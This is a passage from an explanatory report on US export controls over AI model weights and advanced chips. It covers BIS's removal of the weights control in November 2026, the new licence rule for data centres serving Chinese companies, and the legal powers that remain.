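| Cloud provider | refuse to host listed models | harder to run very large models in the United States |
| Business user | no use in certain products or sectors | less American dependence on the model, but no effect on foreign users |

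A licence rule aimed at developers would mostly restrain Americans. The United States could put a Chinese developer on the Entity List or impose sanctions, and Khawam has proposed escalating sanctions against Chinese companies that distil American models. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, doubts that such measures change much, because Chinese authorities reward companies for acquiring AI capabilities by any route. One Beijing development zone refunds 40 per cent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 per cent otherwise. Sun argues that further American chip restrictions make companies depend more on these subsidies and follow the state's priorities more closely. He does not consider enforcement futile, and he admits that this cycle would break if Chinese chips were not good enough to train competitive models.

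Hosting sites are easier to reach. Hugging Face is an American company and could delete K3 within minutes of an order. Users could still get the file from a Chinese site or through BitTorrent. The order would also restrict publication, so it would raise the First Amendment problem again.

Cloud providers are a more effective target for restrictions on the largest models, since few people own enough hardware to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A provider can easily stop offering K3 as a product, but would find it much harder to know what customers run on rented computers, especially if they have altered or renamed the model. Providers outside the United States could also take over the business.

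A ban on business use is the easiest to enforce, because large companies have lawyers and auditors, but those companies are the users least likely to launch a cyberattack. Such a ban is better suited to reducing dependence on China, or exposure to hidden flaws in a model, than to preventing misuse. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) treats the governance of open weights as a balancing act and asks what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. Governments seem able to keep a foreign model out of particular institutions but not out of a country.

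*Responsibility follows control*, a post on the software blog dri.es, proposes different rules for AI developers, hosts and users, based on the decisions each controls. It compares this to how governments handle drink-driving, where carmakers, drivers and bars are each responsible for their own decisions. Blocking the publication of weights would be a rare last resort.

### Limits on Chinese models already in force

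Governments have mostly restricted Chinese AI on their own equipment, where they need little special authority. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in January 2025, and Australia ordered it off federal government systems a few days later under its protective security rules. Congress barred DeepSeek's AI from the Pentagon's systems in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Italy went further in January 2025, using European privacy law to order DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

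Most of these measures applied to DeepSeek's own app or service, which sends data to the company. The privacy order would not stop an Italian bank from running DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers, because the bank's data would never reach China.

The United States does not appear to have a general ban on private companies using Chinese weights. The most likely legal basis for one is a set of Commerce Department rules on information technology from foreign adversaries, which the department used in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky. Those rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts informational materials. Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok, and a company that wanted to keep using K3 could make the same argument.

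Congress avoided this difficulty in 2024 by passing a separate law that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on 170 million Americans. A similar law against Chinese weights would need a different justification, such as evidence of hidden backdoors, because a downloaded model need not send any data to its developer.

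## November 2026: the weights control is formally removed

On 19 November 2026 BIS deleted ECCN 4E091 from the control list, 22 months after creating it and 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce it. The deletion was a small part of a 132-page rule on chips, described in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule's main new control requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. American developers can now send closed weights to most foreign recipients without a licence, while data centres abroad have to find out who owns their customers.

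### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. It deleted the entry for weights and the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, so a chip buyer in Poland or Mexico generally no longer needs American permission. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists three new licence exceptions in the original rule. BIS kept the one called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which helps companies that develop and produce chips abroad.

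BIS also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, but the rule no longer covers weights trained on them. The Emirati company from the earlier example could now send its closed model from Abu Dhabi to Egypt without BIS's permission, unless the licence for its chips forbade it.

In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote only that the AI Diffusion Rule had never been enforced and that the bureau was formalising its May 2025 decision. It gave no reason for dropping the control on weights in particular.

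Deleting an entry does not normally excuse earlier violations. A company that exported controlled weights without a licence on 18 November 2026 could in theory face a penalty until November 2031. A penalty seems unlikely now that BIS has stated in the Federal Register that it never enforced the rule.

### The licence requirement for data centres

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips abroad if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, so it covers one in Norway that serves the German subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users,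 because it did not think they posed the same threat.

The requirement also applies after the original sale. If a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, bought chips to serve a German carmaker and later rented them to a Chinese AI company, the operator would need a licence for the change of use, even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. Data centres that served such customers before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Because they must have the licence by then, and not just apply for it, meeting the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS decides.

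#### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The EAR define a chip's TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the formula multiplies by two because each step is two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

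NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip first sold in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts a multiplication and an addition as separate operations, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so a data centre crosses the threshold with its 759th H100. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion such operations per second and has a TPP of 36,000, so a data centre needs only 334 of them to cross the threshold.

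A cluster at the new threshold is small by the standards of the largest AI companies, which train on many thousands of chips. In January 2025 BIS set each middle-tier country's quota at 790 million TPP, about 66 times the new threshold. Running at 35 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed, a cluster at the threshold would need about six years to perform the 10^26 operations that once defined controlled weights.

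But more efficient training needs far fewer operations. DeepSeek trained V3 using 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A Chinese company with 758 H100s could therefore stay under the threshold and train a model like V3 in about 153 days, although it would need more computing for the experiments that come first.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing the chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites in Malaysia with 500 H100s each would be over the threshold if they worked together for a Chinese customer. It is harder to decide whether the sites are linked if the customer trains separate models at each one and combines the results afterwards.

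#### Five countries and the chip factories

BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It exempted companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter files reports. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investors' newsletter, called this a "carve-out" for the large American cloud companies. A Malaysian competitor would still have to wait for a licence. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

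The rule also covers chips that a company designs and a foreign factory makes. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures for factories to check whether they could make a chip without a licence. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for AI data centres unless they can show otherwise. In November BIS reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is based in a country that faces chip controls.

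### Why the government chose computing power

Existing controls on shipping chips often did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in third countries. BIS (2026) said in its press release that it wanted to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. It argued in the rule that rented chips could help Chinese companies train and run models for weapons design, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation.

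BIS had taken a smaller step on 15 January, when it set conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). Among other conditions, the buyer had to check its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was a major reason for the timing of the November rule. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers and was suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict NVIDIA's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The press release, unusually, attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which wrote it and directed BIS to issue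 it.

Computing power is easier to regulate in practice than weights. A data centre is much harder to hide than a file because it is large, needs a lot of electricity and uses chips from a few suppliers. Officials can count its chips, and the operator can cut off a customer who rents them.

The new control does not replace the old one, because running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. A closed model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, which is about a fiftieth of the threshold. If an American developer sent the weights to a Chinese company, the data centre rule would not stop the company from running the model on a modest number of rented chips.

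Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule. He was a sponsor of the ENFORCE Act of 2024, which would have let the government license exports of AI models, but his statement in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) is about chips and does not mention that BIS had just removed the control on weights.

### Objections from industry and analysts

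Some of the strongest complaints are about past business. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 also covered renting out computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies relied on this when they built data centres in Malaysia. The technology newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) argued that most of this trade was "a system the US government chose, and for good reasons".

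BIS now describes the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments significant but contestable. If BIS treated some of the earlier deals as violations, operators could face penalties for rentals they had thought lawful. The older opinions would be a good defence for a data centre that only rented out chips, but a weaker one for a seller who knew the chips were going to a Chinese-owned company.

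Compliance will also be difficult. An operator has to trace a customer's direct and indirect ownership, and the customer may hide a Chinese parent behind several companies. The EAR usually don't cover foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. BIS has removed that exception here, so a server assembled in Thailand needs checking even if most of its parts are Asian.

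Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, object in *No Red Flags* that the rule leaves important gaps. They point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. No chip leaves the country then, so there is no export for BIS to license. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, might close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it when the rule came out.

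They also estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. A rule on renting has no effect on chips already smuggled in, although the licence requirement for the five countries may make further smuggling harder. Part of their evidence is trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of that gap could arise because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. The analysts infer from average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit that many were AI servers. This is good evidence that valuable servers reached China through other countries, but the trade category also includes ordinary servers, so the statistics cannot confirm the 1.5-gigawatt estimate.

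A week before the rule, the same firm had warned that badly designed restrictions would damage American interests. Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, supported some limits on China but doubted that politicians had thought through the consequences. Soon after the rule, NVIDIA reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that Patel's firm counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That count covers only the first two weeks, and some of the delayed business may resume once BIS grants licences.

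### What American export law covers now

The table assumes that the weights are ordinary commercial ones that no remaining entry describes, which makes them EAR99. A model built specifically to design missiles, for example, might fall under another entry or the State Department's rules on weapons.

| Transaction | Rule that applies | Remaining uncertainty | What a careful company would do |
|---|---|---|---|
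| Closed weights sent to a Chinese company | usually no licence, unless the recipient is on the Entity List, sanctions apply or the exporter knows of a prohibited use | whether the recipient will share them with an intelligence agency or weapons programme | check owners and intended use, and consult BIS if the model has strong cyber or weapons-related abilities |
| Closed weights sent to a company in an allied country | usually no licence | where the recipient will send them next | limit onward transfers by contract and require good security |
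| Closed weights shown to a foreign employee in the United States | probably a deemed export, but usually no licence | whether BIS will impose a requirement by letter | record who has access and be ready to suspend it |
| Remote access to a hosted model | not an export under BIS's older opinions | whether BIS will treat access as an export again, as it did in June | screen large customers and be able to block groups of users |
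| Open publication of weights | no licence, and the published weights are outside the EAR | whether BIS could lawfully change this | test the model first and publish without limits on redistribution |
| A model trained for a Chinese company in a third country | licence for the chips if the computing power exceeds 12,000,000 TPP; no separate control on the finished weights | how to count linked sites and indirect customers | trace ownership, count the chips and get the licence before starting |

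The first row shows the largest change on paper, because under ECCN 4E091 BIS would presumably have refused a licence. The developer now mainly has to check who the company is and what it intends to do. Developers still have a commercial reason not to sell, since the buyer could become a competitor, but one short of money might accept the risk.

A developer needs records of its employees' nationalities to apply the deemed-export rule, but American law limits when employers can treat staff differently because of nationality. The developer could collect this information separately from hiring decisions and use it only if BIS imposed a restriction.

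Remote access is the least settled issue. Wiley reads the November rule as narrowing, but not completely overturning, BIS's older position on hosted software. The rule concerns computing power and does not settle whether Lutnick was right in June to treat use of Fable 5 as an export.

A developer could still come under the new rule if it runs its model abroad. BIS included "direct or indirect access" to computing power and mentioned running models as well as training them. Suppose an American developer reserves 800 H100s in Dublin to answer one Chinese company's questions. BIS might call this indirect access, because the chips are used only for that customer and the total is above the threshold, even though the customer never controls them. The case for indirect access would be much weaker if the same customer used a few minutes of computing a day on servers shared with thousands of others.

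In the last row, BIS controls the training but not the trained weights. If the data centre in Johor gets its licence, the Chinese customer can take the weights home unless BIS has added a condition against it. The customer can also do this without a licence if it used fewer chips than the threshold, in which case only the older end-use and end-user rules might still stop the supplier.

### The powers BIS could still use for weights

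BIS could stop a particular transfer without a new entry on the control list by sending another is-informed letter. A letter about weights leaving the country would have a stronger legal basis than the June letter about customers using a model online, because a file sent abroad is plainly an export. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS has to know about the planned transfer in time.

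The end-use and end-user rules also apply to EAR99 items, including weights. A developer needs a licence if it knows the weights are going to a Chinese military-intelligence agency or a programme for weapons of mass destruction. These rules work poorly against a buyer who conceals its purpose, particularly since the same general-purpose model can serve both a software company and an intelligence service.

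The Entity List avoids the need to prove what a buyer will do with each item. BIS added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, so an American developer needs a licence to send it even EAR99 weights. But companies can set up new affiliates faster than BIS can list them. BIS wrote a rule extending such restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but has suspended it.

Interim controls on emerging technology, which Lutnick used in June for two named models, could cover every developer of a given type of model. BIS could publish the technical criteria so that all companies could see whether they were covered. BIS would still face the House members' question about interagency review and public notice.

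After the June order, the law firm Mayer Brown suggested the temporary classification 0Y521, which is for items that BIS thinks need control but that no entry describes. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so weights would be 0E521 if treated as technology and 0D521 if treated as software. BIS publishes a description of the item with the agreement of the Defense and State departments, and exporters then generally need a licence for every destination except Canada.

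A useful precedent is BIS's use of 0D521 in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to identify objects in satellite and aerial images. A 0D521 listing lasts one year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. To extend the listing, BIS normally has to show that the United States has proposed an international control on the same item.

For weights, a 0Y521 listing would be more open than a letter because it would be a published rule that applied to all developers. Its time limit would also force BIS to reconsider the control as models improved. But BIS would have to write a technical description based on operations, parameters or tested abilities, the same choice that made ECCN 4E091 hard to define. A description based on hacking tests would track the danger more closely than the 10^26-operation threshold did, but developers could not classify their own models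 if the tests were secret. The listing would not by itself cover API customers or published weights, and it would require licences for many foreign employees unless BIS exempted them.

As of 5 December 2026, BIS is not known to have proposed a new control on weights, either in the November rule or since. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres.
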